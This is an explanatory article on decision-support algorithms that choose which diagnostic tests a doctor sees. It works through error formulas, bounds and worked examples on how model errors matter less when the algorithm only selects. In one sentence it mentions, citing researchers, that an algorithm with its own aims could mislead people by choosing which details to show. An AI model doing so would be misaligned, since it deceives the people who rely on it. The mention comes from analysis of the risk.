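# How errors in an algorithm's model affect decisions when the algorithm selects information and a human decides

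## What does it mean for an algorithm to select information instead of deciding?

In algorithm-assisted decision making, a computer program helps people make a judgement they used to make alone. In the usual example, a doctor whose patient has chest pain could order a dozen tests but has time and money for only two or three. An algorithm picks the tests, and the doctor reads the results and makes the diagnosis.

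The program in this example is a selecting algorithm, which chooses what information a person sees and leaves the prediction, here a diagnosis, to that person. If the software concluded that the patient probably has a blocked artery, and the doctor could accept or overrule that answer, it would be a recommending algorithm. If its answer went straight into the record as the diagnosis, it would be a deciding algorithm. All three could use an identical statistical model.

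Whether the algorithm selects or decides matters most when its model is wrong, as every such model is to some degree. An algorithm that makes the diagnosis itself will give too much weight to a test it overrates. If it only selects tests, the same mistake can lead it to order a test it should have skipped, or skip one it should have ordered, but the doctor still interprets the results in her own way.

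Researchers have built both kinds of system. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) presents ACTMED, which supports a clinician by using language models to estimate how much each available test would help with a diagnosis and choosing tests based on those estimates. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which also chooses tests, up to three per round, but counts as a deciding algorithm because it gives the final diagnosis too.

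In another example, from hiring, *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) describes an algorithm that shows a manager a few details from each job application. Guo and Spiess see two advantages over a recommendation alone. The manager can combine the details with things only she knows, and the details stay true even if the algorithm is poor, since it can only select from what the application already contains.

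### A doctor with fixed beliefs

The cleanest account of a selecting algorithm comes from Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, which they revised in February 2026. Their model has an outcome y that the doctor wants to predict, say the severity of a disease on some scale, and n pieces of information about the patient, which they call features. Here each feature is the result of one test. The outcome is a weighted sum:

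y = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

In this formula, xᵢ is the result of test i, and aᵢ is its coefficient, or weight, in the true relationship. The constant c is the same for every patient. There is no random noise, so anyone who had all the results and the right weights would predict perfectly.

Tests come in different units, so Noti and colleagues standardise each result by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much results vary. A standardised result of 0 is average, and a result of 1 is one standard deviation above average. A test's coefficient, aᵢ, then reflects how much its results vary as well as how much each unit matters. A substance that matters a great deal per milligram but hardly varies between patients gets a small aᵢ, which is right because measuring it would seldom distinguish one patient from another. The model also assumes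 that the results are independent, so that one result gives no information about another. Real test results are often related, but the assumption makes it possible to judge each test separately.

The doctor has weights of her own, hᵢ, and her own constant, c̄. In the simplest version these never change, however many patients she sees, although most of the paper concerns doctors who learn. She predicts

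c̄ + the sum of hᵢxᵢ over the tests she has seen

When the decision-maker has not seen a test result, she assumes it is average. Average is zero on the standardised scale, so the test adds nothing to her sum.

The algorithm has an estimate a′ᵢ of the true weight of test i and an estimate h′ᵢ of the doctor's weight for that test. It uses these estimates to choose at most k tests, where k is the budget, before anyone has the results. A model error, or misspecification, is a difference between an estimate and the true quantity, for example between a′ᵢ and aᵢ. Noti and colleagues begin with an algorithm whose estimates are all exact (a′ = a and h′ = h), and the calculations below also use exact estimates.

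Two parallel sets of weights are an old idea in psychology. In the lens model, based on Egon Brunswik's work, one set of correlations links each clue to the patient's true condition, and a second set links the same clues to the clinician's judgement. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies this model to nurses. A research plan in the same tradition, *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, cautions that a linear formula can predict a physician's judgements accurately without showing what the physician was thinking. So hᵢ measures how much the doctor's prediction changes when the result of test i changes, whether or not the doctor has such a number in mind.

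### The doctor's error

Subtract the doctor's prediction from the true outcome, and this remains:

(c − c̄) + the sum of aᵢxᵢ over hidden tests + the sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)xᵢ over shown tests

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the square of this difference over all patients. Squaring a sum gives the square of every term, plus products of different terms. Those products average out to zero, because the results are independent and each has an average of zero. Each squared result xᵢ² averages to exactly 1, thanks to the standardising. That leaves

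MSE = (c − c̄)² + the sum of aᵢ² over hidden tests + the sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over shown tests

Each hidden test adds the square of its true weight to the doctor's loss, and each shown test adds the square of her mistake about that weight. The constant adds the same amount whichever tests she sees, so no selecting algorithm can change that amount. The algorithm's estimates, a′ and h′, don't appear in the formula. They affect the loss only by determining which tests are shown, which limits how much errors in them can increase it.

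### What a test is worth

Showing test i replaces aᵢ² with (aᵢ − hᵢ)² in the doctor's error. Noti and colleagues define the value of a feature as the reduction that this brings:

value of test i = aᵢ² − (aᵢ − hᵢ)² = 2aᵢhᵢ − hᵢ²

The first part, aᵢ², is the test's informativeness, meaning the error it would remove if the doctor weighed it correctly. The second part, (aᵢ − hᵢ)², is the divergence between her weight and the true one.

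Suppose a test's true weight is positive. A doctor who gives the test exactly that weight gets its full informativeness. She gets three quarters of it if her weight is half or one and a half times the true weight, and none if she ignores the test (hᵢ = 0) or gives it double the true weight. Above double, the test's value is negative because she overshoots so far that she would have done better to assume an average result. The value is also negative whenever she has the direction wrong and reads a bad sign as a good one.

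Each test has its own separate term in the error, so the value of a set of tests is the sum of their individual values. With 20 tests and a budget of five, the algorithm therefore doesn't need to compare all 21,700 possible selections of up to five tests. It computes the 20 values, sorts them, and takes tests from the top until it reaches its budget or runs out of tests with a positive value, so it may well select fewer than five.

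### Three tests, eight selections

A small example with three tests and invented weights shows the rule at work. The true weights are a = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so test 1 is the most informative. The doctor's weights are h = (0.8, 0.2, 0.15). She has test 2 exactly right, overrates test 3 somewhat, and gives test 1 more than two and a half times its proper weight. The values are:

- test 1: 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16
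- test 2: 0.04 − 0 = 0.04
- test 3: 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075

The rule therefore selects test 2 if the budget is one, and tests 2 and 3 if the budget is two or three. Three tests allow only eight selections, few enough to check by hand. The table lists what each test adds to the doctor's error, assuming her constant is correct.

| Tests shown | From test 1 | From test 2 | From test 3 | Mean squared error |
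|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.1325 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.2925 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0025 | **0.0925** |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2525 |

Every selection that includes test 1 is worse than showing the doctor nothing. An algorithm that ranked the tests by informativeness alone would pick tests 1 and 2, and the doctor's error would be 0.26, almost three times her error with tests 2 and 3.

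The doctor in the example makes smaller errors when she doesn't see test 1, even though it is the best test, because she gives its result too much weight. For a patient whose result is two standard deviations above average, the result truly adds 0.6 to the outcome. The doctor adds 1.6 when she sees it, so she is off by 1.0, whereas she would be off by only 0.6 if she never saw it and added nothing. The two errors are in the same proportion for every other result, high or low, so seeing test 1 doesn't improve her estimates for any group of patients.

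The test itself is fine. If the doctor's weight for it fell from 0.8 to 0.5, which is still far too high, the test's value would be 0.05 and it would go to the top of the list.

This result is compatible with the familiar principle that free information can't hurt on average. Allenbrand (2026) proves a version of that principle in *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests. Before costs, the expected benefit of a test is never below zero. The proof assumes a clinician who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule, the correct formula for taking in new evidence, and then picks the best treatment. Noti and colleagues drop the assumption that the person reads the evidence correctly, so the guarantee no longer holds.

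### Do real doctors misjudge tests this badly?

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners. It described patients to them and asked how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. It then used the answers to calculate the likelihood ratio each practitioner had implicitly used, which is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease.

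After a positive exercise stress test, the median practitioner multiplied the odds of heart disease by 21, but the evidence supports a factor between 2.0 and 2.7. For a chest X-ray that showed pneumonia, the median factor was 4.8, and the evidence supports 2.6. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer to a quarter or less, but the median practitioner left them unchanged, much like a doctor with a weight of zero. For a positive urine culture, the overall median factor was 9.0, exactly what the evidence supports, but the median was 5.1 among doctors in training and 27 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

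These figures correspond only roughly to h and a, because they concern different diseases and because a likelihood ratio multiplies odds, while a coefficient adds to a score. Still, they suggest that the doctor in the example is plausible.

The survey also suggests a limit on what any selecting algorithm could achieve. Most of the overestimation that Morgan and colleagues found was present before the test. Practitioners estimated an 80% chance of pneumonia before testing, while the evidence supports 25% to 42%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a study of 414 doctors in Istanbul, also found estimates that were too high before and after testing. An initial estimate that is too high resembles an error in the doctor's constant c̄, the only part of her error that stays the same whatever the algorithm selects.

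### When more information hurts even a well-informed reader

An algorithm can have reasons other than wrong weights to withhold information. In the model of Guo and Spiess, the person knows exactly how the features of a case tend to go together. Unlike in other models, the algorithm sees the whole case before choosing what to show. It can show different details for different cases and leave out a true detail that would push a particular estimate the wrong way.

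Guo and Spiess tested case-by-case selection in a simulation with survey data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. A formula stood in for the human reader. It took the details at face value and drew no conclusions from what was missing, so the results show what is possible in principle, not how people behave. When the algorithm could show up to ten features per home, choosing them separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. The error was also smaller than when all 43 features were shown.

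## Why can errors in the algorithm's model matter less when it only selects information?

An algorithm with exact estimates always picks the best set of tests. A real one will have some of the true weights wrong, so that a′ᵢ differs from aᵢ. Suppose that it still knows exactly how the doctor reads each test. It then computes

estimated value of test i = 2a′ᵢhᵢ − hᵢ²

The true value has aᵢ in place of a′ᵢ, so the estimated and true values differ by 2(a′ᵢ − aᵢ)hᵢ. If a′ᵢ is within εᵢ of aᵢ, the estimated value is off by at most 2εᵢ|hᵢ|. Noti and colleagues call this bound the error margin of the test.

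The margin for error in the algorithm's model depends on how much weight the doctor gives the test, because that determines how far the result moves her prediction. If the result barely changes her prediction, it hardly matters whether the algorithm overrates the test.

Because these estimates only determine which tests the doctor sees, she will make the same diagnoses with two algorithms that pick the same tests, even if their estimates are very different. An error in the algorithm's estimate of the constant c has no effect.

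As the algorithm's estimates get worse, the doctor's error stays the same until a test enters or leaves the selection. It then jumps and stays at the new level until the selection changes again. Mathematically, the loss is a sum of step functions.

### Three tests with wrong weights

The example with three tests shows where the steps are. The true weights of the tests were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the doctor's weights were 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, and the best selection was tests 2 and 3. The example is from Noti and colleagues. The thresholds below are not in their paper but follow from its formula for value.

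With a budget of three, the algorithm shows every test whose estimated value is positive. Because all the doctor's weights are positive, these are the tests for which a′ᵢ is more than half of hᵢ.

| Test | Right choice | The choice changes when | Size of error needed | Jump in the doctor's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hide | a′₁ rises above 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | show | a′₂ falls below 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
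| 3 | show | a′₃ falls below 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.0075 |

Suppose the algorithm's estimates for tests 2 and 3 are correct. When a′₁, its estimate of test 1's weight, is 0.3, 0.35 or 0.39, the doctor's error is 0.0925, the lowest possible. Just above 0.4, the algorithm starts to order test 1 and her error jumps to 0.2525, where it stays even if the estimate is 1 or 10. Underestimating test 1's weight does no harm, because the algorithm is right to leave that test out. Overestimating the weights of tests 2 and 3 is likewise harmless here.

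If all three estimates are wrong at once, each by up to ε, the selection doesn't change when ε is below 0.025. Between 0.025 and 0.1, the algorithm may drop test 3, which raises the doctor's error by 0.0075. Above 0.1, it may get all three choices wrong and show her only test 1, which raises her error from 0.0925 to 0.30. This increase of 0.2075 is the largest possible, however large ε becomes, because it is the difference between the best and worst of the eight subsets.

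A tighter budget changes the thresholds because selecting one test can exclude another. With a budget of one, the right choice is test 2. The algorithm selects test 3 instead if it underrates test 2 so much that a′₂ falls below about 0.119. This takes a smaller error than in the table, where the threshold is 0.1, but the loss is also smaller, 0.0325 instead of 0.04, because the doctor still gets a fairly useful test. Test 1 replaces test 2 only if a′₁ exceeds 0.425, and the loss is then 0.20.

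### A bound for any number of tests

Noti and colleagues prove a general limit, their Proposition 6.2. Call the best set of tests A\* and the set that the algorithm actually picks A. The selection loss is the extra error the doctor makes because she sees A instead of A\*, which equals the total true value of A\* minus the total true value of A. The proposition is that

selection loss ≤ the sum of the error margins of all tests that are in one set but not in the other

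The proof takes five steps.

1. Tests that are in both sets add the same value to each, so they cancel. Only the wrongly dropped tests (in A\* but not in A) and the wrongly added tests (in A but not in A\*) are left.
2. Pair each dropped test with an added one. If there are more of one kind than the other, make up the numbers with dummy tests that have a value of zero and no error margin. A dummy stands for a place in the selection that the algorithm left empty, or should have.
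3. Take one pair, a dropped test i and an added test j. The algorithm preferred j, so its estimated value for j was at least as high as its estimated value for i.
4. The estimate for i can be below the true value of i by at most i's margin, and the estimate for j can be above the true value of j by at most j's margin. For j to come out ahead, the true value of i can therefore exceed the true value of j by no more than the two margins added together.
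5. Add up these differences over all the pairs. The left side is the selection loss, and the right side is the sum of the margins.

The algorithm can confuse two tests only if the gap between their true values is smaller than its combined errors in estimating them. Small errors can therefore swap only tests that are close in value, so the doctor loses little by getting the wrong one. It takes a large error to swap tests whose values are far apart.

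If every estimate of a true weight is within the same distance ε of the truth, the proposition becomes Corollary 6.4:

selection loss ≤ 2ε × the sum of |hᵢ| over the tests on which the two sets differ

In the example with a budget of three, wrongly adding test 1 requires an error of 0.1, and the bound is 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16. The bound is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 for test 2 and 2 × 0.025 × 0.15 = 0.0075 for test 3. Each bound equals the jump in the table, so no smaller bound can hold in every case. Tests 1 and 2 tolerate the same error, but a mistake about test 1 does four times as much harm because the doctor gives it four times the weight.

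Past the threshold, the bound overstates the loss. At a′₁ = 1, the algorithm's error is 0.7 and the bound has grown to 1.12, but the real loss is still 0.16.

The proof does not depend on which estimates are wrong, in which direction or why, so the same bound covers errors from biased data and from chance. The bound, 0.2075, also covers deliberate sabotage, provided that the algorithm has to choose before anyone has the results. Guo and Spiess point out that an algorithm with aims of its own could mislead people by leaving out the most relevant details. If it saw the whole case first, as in their model, it could pick the results that would most mislead the doctor about each patient, and her average error could then be higher than with any fixed selection.

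A bounded loss can still be large, because the bound depends on the doctor's weights. Suppose her weight for test 1 were 3 instead of 0.8. The algorithm would show her the test only if it estimated the true weight at more than 1.5, five times its actual value. If it did, her error would rise by 7.2, many times what she would lose by seeing no tests at all.

### Worst case and average

The corollary describes the most harm an error of a given size can do. The average harm depends on how often the gap between two tests is narrow enough for the error to matter. Noti and colleagues don't calculate this average, but it is easy to work out in a simple case.

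Suppose one program chooses between two tests in many situations, involving many diseases and doctors. In each situation, the first test is better than the second by g, which is negative if the first test is worse. All values of g between −G and G are equally likely. The program always overestimates g by e, where e is no larger than G.

It then picks the wrong test whenever g is between −e and 0. This happens in a share e/(2G) of situations. The loss in those situations is anywhere from nothing to e, and e/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives

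average selection loss = e/(2G) × e/2 = e²/(4G)

With G = 0.2 and e = 0.04, the program picks the wrong test in 10% of situations and loses 0.02 on average when it does. Over all situations, the average loss is 0.002, a twentieth of the worst case of 0.04. Halving e halves the worst case but cuts the average loss to a quarter, because the program makes half as many mistakes and loses half as much on each. The average loss grows with e until e reaches G, at which point the program always picks the first test and loses G/4 on average, here 0.05.

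This average is over situations, not patients. For one doctor and one pair of tests, g is a single fixed number. If the program gets that comparison wrong, all her patients get the worse test, even though such mistakes are rare elsewhere.

The result also depends on the gaps being spread out. If every gap were 0.03, and each test were equally likely to be the better one, an error of 0.04 would lead to the wrong choice half the time. The average loss would be 0.015, more than seven times as high as with uniformly distributed gaps. An error causes the most loss when many gaps are slightly smaller than it.

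### The margin condition

Statisticians have a standard way to express how common narrow gaps are. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) studies programs that sort cases into two classes. Each program estimates the probability that a case belongs to the first class, and assigns it there if the estimate is at least one half. It makes the wrong choice only when the true probability and the estimate are on opposite sides of one half, so the estimate's error must be at least as large as the distance between the true probability and one half. The fourth step of the proof above uses the same reasoning.

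Their margin condition limits the share of close cases. For every distance t,

share of cases whose true probability is within t of one half ≤ C₀t^α

Here C₀ is a constant, and α measures how quickly cases thin out near the dividing line. The share excludes exact ties, where both answers are equally good. Under this condition, if the estimated probability is never off by more than e, the program's error rate exceeds the best possible rate by at most 2C₀ × e^(1+α). One factor of e comes from how much each wrong choice raises the chance of error, and the factor e^α comes from the number of wrong choices.

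When α is 0, the condition rules nothing out and the loss may be proportional to the error. When α is 1, the loss is at most proportional to the square of the error. Uniform gaps are an example, because the share of gaps narrower than t is t/G. When no cases lie within some distance of the line, which Audibert and Tsybakov write as α = ∞, any error smaller than that distance causes no loss. The three tests are an example, since errors below 0.025 change nothing.

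The guarantee requires the estimate to be good in every case. Often a developer knows only that it is good on average, and it may be poor in the close cases. Audibert and Tsybakov also prove a weaker bound for this situation. With α = 1, halving the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) lowers the bound by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4.

### From two options to many

The same logic carries over from yes-or-no decisions to a choice among many tests. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) studies problems where the goal is to find the plan that minimizes a weighted sum with uncertain weights, such as the fastest delivery route when travel times are uncertain. Noti and colleagues don't cite this work, but their selection problem has the same form. Each test gets a 1 if the doctor sees it and a 0 if she doesn't, and this number is multiplied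 by the test's value. The algorithm's goal is to maximize the sum of these products with at most k ones.

Hu and colleagues assume that the gap between the best plan and the next best is rarely narrow, as the margin condition requires. They show that α is 1 when the costs depend linearly on the circumstances and the cases are not too concentrated in any narrow range of circumstances. The squared law is therefore a reasonable default, though it may not always hold.

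The simplest example has a single number x, uniform between −1 and 1, and a decision that should switch at x = 0. A program that switches at θ instead adds θ²/2 to the average loss. This matches the formula e²/(4G). The losses from the two options differ by 2x, which is uniform between −2 and 2, so G = 2. The program misjudges this difference by e = 2θ.

*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, October 2026) gives a more general proof. In any single case, a small error in the costs either leaves the chosen plan unchanged or switches it to a different one. But an error of size ε can change the plan only in cases within roughly ε of a boundary where the best plan changes, and each change adds a loss of roughly ε. Averaged over cases that vary smoothly, the loss therefore grows with ε². For one boundary and uniform gaps, the paper's formula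 reduces to e²/(4G).

They checked this in simulations with three differently shaped sets of possible plans: a triangle, a pentagon and a cube. The loss grew in proportion to the error raised to a power between 1.980 and 2.016, close to the predicted 2. The match got worse for larger errors, as expected, because the theorem concerns small ones.

Choices on a continuous scale, such as an amount rather than an option from a list, need an extra condition. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) requires the estimation error to vary smoothly, so that neighbouring choices get similar errors. A moderately accurate estimate of value can then produce a much more accurate choice.

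### Errors that more data won't fix

These results matter in practice because the algorithm's errors usually shrink as it learns from more data. The error in an estimated weight typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past cases. If the loss is proportional to the square of the error, the loss falls in proportion to 1/n, which is much faster.

Hu and colleagues saw this in simulations of their simple example, where they compared two ways to build the program. The first fits a model to predict as accurately as possible, then picks the plan that looks cheapest. The second tunes the model directly to make good decisions. Doubling the data cut the loss by about half with the first method and by a little over a third with the second. The first method's faster improvement was surprising because its model is trained without regard to the decision.

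But the theory assumes that the model has the right form, meaning that some setting of its weights would make it correct. If the true relationship is curved and the model allows only straight lines, no amount of data will remove the error. Hu and colleagues also tested models of the wrong form, in a simulated search for the shortest path through a grid with 40 links. Tuning directly for decisions did better than fitting first, though its results could still be poor. With a more flexible model, fitting first did nearly as well as it had with the correct form. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude, for a wider class of problems, that tuning for decisions helps when the model is wrong but fitting first can be better when it is nearly right.

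If a selecting algorithm's model has the wrong form, the errors in a′ level off at some size. The bound of Noti and colleagues still holds in their linear model, because it doesn't depend on where the errors in a′ came from. If the remaining errors are small compared with most gaps between tests, the doctor will usually still see the right tests. If they are large, she may keep getting the wrong ones however many patients' records the developers add. The developers might then do better to judge each selection by how accurate doctors' diagnoses were after they saw those tests, which is the counterpart of tuning for decisions. That requires records of what the doctors concluded as well as what was wrong with the patients.

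## How costly are the same errors when the algorithm makes the prediction itself?

Noti and colleagues analyse model errors only for an algorithm that selects information for a human. They don't calculate the effect of the same errors if the algorithm also made the diagnosis, but the comparisons below follow from their formulas.

Suppose the software that orders the tests now writes the diagnosis too. It has its own weights and its own constant, so it predicts

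c′ + the sum of a′ᵢxᵢ over the tests it uses

The formula for the doctor's error holds for anyone who predicts in this way. With a′ in place of h and c′ in place of c̄, it gives the error of the deciding algorithm:

MSE = (c − c′)² + the sum of aᵢ² over unused tests + the sum of (aᵢ − a′ᵢ)² over used tests

When the algorithm makes the prediction itself, its estimates appear directly in the formula for the error, unlike in the formula for the doctor's error. If the algorithm can use every test, the middle sum disappears. The algorithm's extra error, compared with a perfect model, is then the sum of (a′ᵢ − aᵢ)² over all tests, plus the error from the constant. There are no thresholds, so even a tiny mistake about a weight adds some error, and a mistake twice as large adds four times as much.

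The software's predictions also depend on its constant, c′. If the developers trained the software at a hospital with unusually sick patients, c′ may be too high, and the software will overstate the severity of every patient's disease at other hospitals. The same error is harmless when the algorithm only selects information, because the doctor uses her own constant (which may also be wrong). The comparisons below assume that both constants are correct.

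### Choosing tests and weighing them

On a budget, a deciding algorithm also has to choose its tests. It takes the ones with the largest weights by its own estimates, positive or negative, because it expects to read every test correctly. Its extra error then has two parts:

(informativeness of the best k tests − informativeness of the tests it uses) + the sum of (aᵢ − a′ᵢ)² over the tests it uses

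Suppose the three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the algorithm can use only one. It has the first two weights right but puts the third at 0.6. It therefore uses test 3 instead of test 1, which raises its error by 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. It then gives the result six times its proper weight, which adds another 0.25. Its total error is 0.38, compared with 0.14 if it used no tests.

A selecting algorithm with the same estimates also picks test 3 when it works with a doctor whose weights are all correct. But the doctor interprets the result correctly, so she loses only the 0.08. It also takes a larger error to make the selecting algorithm choose the wrong test. The deciding algorithm switches to test 3 when its estimate of test 3's weight exceeds 0.3, while the selecting algorithm switches only above 0.5. The doctor gives test 3 little weight, so an error in that estimate changes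 the test's estimated value less.

### When the doctor's weights are right

The comparison is simplest when the doctor has correct weights, there is no limit on tests, and the algorithm is wrong about only one test. The algorithm's estimate of that test's weight is a′ = r·a, where a is the true weight. The algorithm doubles the weight if r is 2, ignores the test if r is 0, and gets the direction wrong if r is negative.

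When the algorithm makes the decision, the loss is (1 − r)²a². When it selects information for the doctor instead, it estimates the test's value as 2a′h − h², which equals (2r − 1)a² because h = a. If r is above 1/2, it orders the test and the doctor loses nothing. Otherwise, it hides the test and she loses all of its informativeness, a².

| r | Loss if the algorithm decides | Loss if it selects |
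|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4a² | a² |
| 0 | a² | a² |
| 0.25 | 0.56a² | a² |
| 0.5 | 0.25a² | a² |
| 0.75 | 0.06a² | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a² | 0 |
| 3 | 4a² | 0 |

Selecting is safer than deciding when the algorithm overrates the test, has its sign wrong, or underrates it by less than half. The two arrangements do equally well at r = 0, where neither uses the test. Deciding is better when r is between 0 and 1/2. For example, a deciding algorithm that gives a good test 40% of its proper weight still gets 64% of the possible benefit. A selecting algorithm with the same estimate hides a result that the doctor would have read perfectly, because by that estimate she gives the test two and a half times its true weight.

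Errors in that range are common because statisticians often shrink estimated weights towards zero on purpose, for example with ridge regression, a standard method for noisy data. Shrinking can make predictions more accurate, and shrinking somewhat too far does little harm when the algorithm makes the decision itself. The same estimates could be a poor choice for an algorithm that selects information, because a weight below half its true value may leave the doctor without the test altogether.

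Most of selection's advantage comes from very bad estimates, so its average size depends on how wrong the estimates tend to be. If r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the average loss is not much higher for deciding (0.33a²) than for selecting (0.25a²). If r is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 3, the average loss is 1.33a² for deciding and 0.375a² for selecting.

### When the doctor's weights are wrong

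The doctor in the three-test example overrates test 3 somewhat and test 1 badly (a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.3). With no limit on the number of tests, the best possible selection leaves her with an error of 0.0925. An algorithm that makes the prediction itself with exact weights has no error, so it does better than the doctor whichever tests are selected for her.

Suppose first that only the estimate for test 1 is wrong. At a′₁ = 0.4, the deciding algorithm's error is 0.01. Just above that value, the selecting algorithm begins to order test 1 and the doctor's error jumps to 0.2525, so a slight overestimate does far more harm through the doctor than in the algorithm's own prediction. At a′₁ = −0.3, where the estimate has the wrong sign, the deciding algorithm does worse than the doctor. Its error is 0.36, while hers stays at 0.0925 because the selecting algorithm correctly hides the test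 from her.

Overall, the deciding algorithm has a smaller error than the doctor when a′₁ is between roughly 0 and 0.8. At 0, the algorithm ignores test 1, which puts it in nearly the same position as a doctor who never sees the result. At 0.8, it overrates the test exactly as much as the doctor does.

The table shows what happens when all three estimates are off by the same amount ε.

| ε | Deciding algorithm's error | Doctor's error, all weights overestimated | Doctor's error, all weights underestimated |
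|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0925 | 0.0925 |
| 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.0925 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.0675 | 0.2525 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.2525 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.2525 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.2525 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2525 | 0.14 |

The deciding algorithm's error is 3ε² whether it overestimates or underestimates every weight by ε. If it overestimates them all, it does better than the doctor until ε is about 0.29. If it underestimates them all, it does better until ε is about 0.22, by which point it has the wrong sign on the weights of tests 2 and 3. If it overestimates some and underestimates others, the doctor starts to do as well at an ε between 0.18 and 0.32, depending on the combination. The true weights average 0.2, so the algorithm has to be wrong by about as much as a typical weight before the doctor does as well.

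### How bad does the model have to be?

The same reasoning gives limits for any number of tests, if there is no budget. For every test, the best selection gives the doctor the smaller of the two possible errors, aᵢ² and (aᵢ − hᵢ)², and the worst gives her the larger. So a deciding algorithm is certain to be more accurate if

the sum of (a′ᵢ − aᵢ)² < the sum of the smaller of aᵢ² and (aᵢ − hᵢ)²

and certain to be less accurate if its error exceeds the sum of the larger ones. In the example these limits are 0.0925 and 0.30. Between them, the answer depends on which tests the algorithm's errors cause it to show.

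If the doctor's weights are perfect, the lower limit is zero, so an algorithm that makes the decision itself has no margin in which it is sure to do better. That margin grows as her reading of the tests gets worse.

Three tests with invented weights may not be representative. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) drew both the true weights and the person's initial weights at random between 0 and 1 for their simulations. Their tests were correlated, but if we draw the weights the same way and make the tests independent, we can calculate the errors exactly. The doctor's average error per test is 1/3 if she sees nothing, 1/6 if she sees everything, and 5/48 (about 0.10) if the algorithm selects perfectly. An algorithm that makes the prediction itself from all the tests does better than the doctor with perfect selection if its typical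 error in a weight (the root mean square) is below 0.32.

If the selecting algorithm has the same errors as the deciding one, the crossover occurs at a larger error. It is at about 0.40 when both overestimate every weight by the same amount, and about 0.46 when both underestimate. These errors are again large, because the true weights average 0.5 here.

In the same calculation, when every estimate is too high by a small amount e, the deciding algorithm loses e² per test. The selecting algorithm loses about e²/2, averaged over all combinations of true weights and doctors' weights. Both losses grow with the square of the error, so selection only halves the loss from small errors. Its larger benefit is that the selecting algorithm's loss stops growing at 1/16 per test, because the doctor then sees everything and larger overestimates can't change that.

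### Robustness and accuracy

A system is robust if errors in its model change the result only a little, and accurate if the result is good. A program that didn't use its model and ordered the same two tests for every patient would be perfectly robust, whatever its accuracy.

Having the algorithm select information instead of making the prediction limits the harm from a bad model but gives up part of the benefit of a good one. In the three-test example, perfect selection reduces error only about a third as much as an algorithm that decides using an exact model. But the doctor's error has an upper limit however bad the model is, and the deciding algorithm's error does not. Whether selection is better therefore depends on how likely very bad models are.

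Guan and colleagues found that errors of up to 50% in what the algorithm assumed about the person and about the correlations cut performance by less than 20%. This is evidence of robustness rather than accuracy. It helps someone who has already decided to use a selecting algorithm, but choosing between selecting and deciding requires comparing the two errors themselves.

### Are people good at the part that selection leaves to them?

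Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed psychology studies in which people and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes from the same information. He argued that experts are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it. When an algorithm selects the information and a human decides, the algorithm takes over the part Dawes thought experts do well and leaves them the part he thought they do badly.

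In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The doctors' ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

The formulas could do well even with poor weights. For each of five data sets, Dawes and a colleague built 10,000 formulas with the right signs but weights of random size. On average, these did better than the human judges on four data sets and equally well on the fifth. For instance, when graduate students in Illinois predicted other students' grades, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. The random formulas reached 0.51, equal weights 0.60 and the best possible weights 0.69. So an algorithm that makes the prediction itself can have a model with quite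 inaccurate weights and still be more accurate than the people it would replace.

Dawes also compared judges with formulas that were fitted to their own judgements and applied each judge's usual weights consistently. In all five data sets, the formulas did better on average than the judges. Like these formulas, the doctor in Noti and colleagues' paper gives a result the same weight every time she sees it, until she learns otherwise. A real doctor is less consistent, so the calculations above probably overstate how well a human would decide.

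But Dawes measured success by correlation, which largely reflects whether a formula ranks cases in the right order and is unaffected by whether its predictions are too large or too small overall. In the three-test example, a formula that gives every test a weight of 0.2 has the same correlation with the true outcome (0.93) as one that gives every test a weight of 1, but the mean squared error rises from 0.02 to 1.94. If a selecting algorithm gave every test a weight of 1, it would show the doctor all three tests, and her error would be 0.2525.

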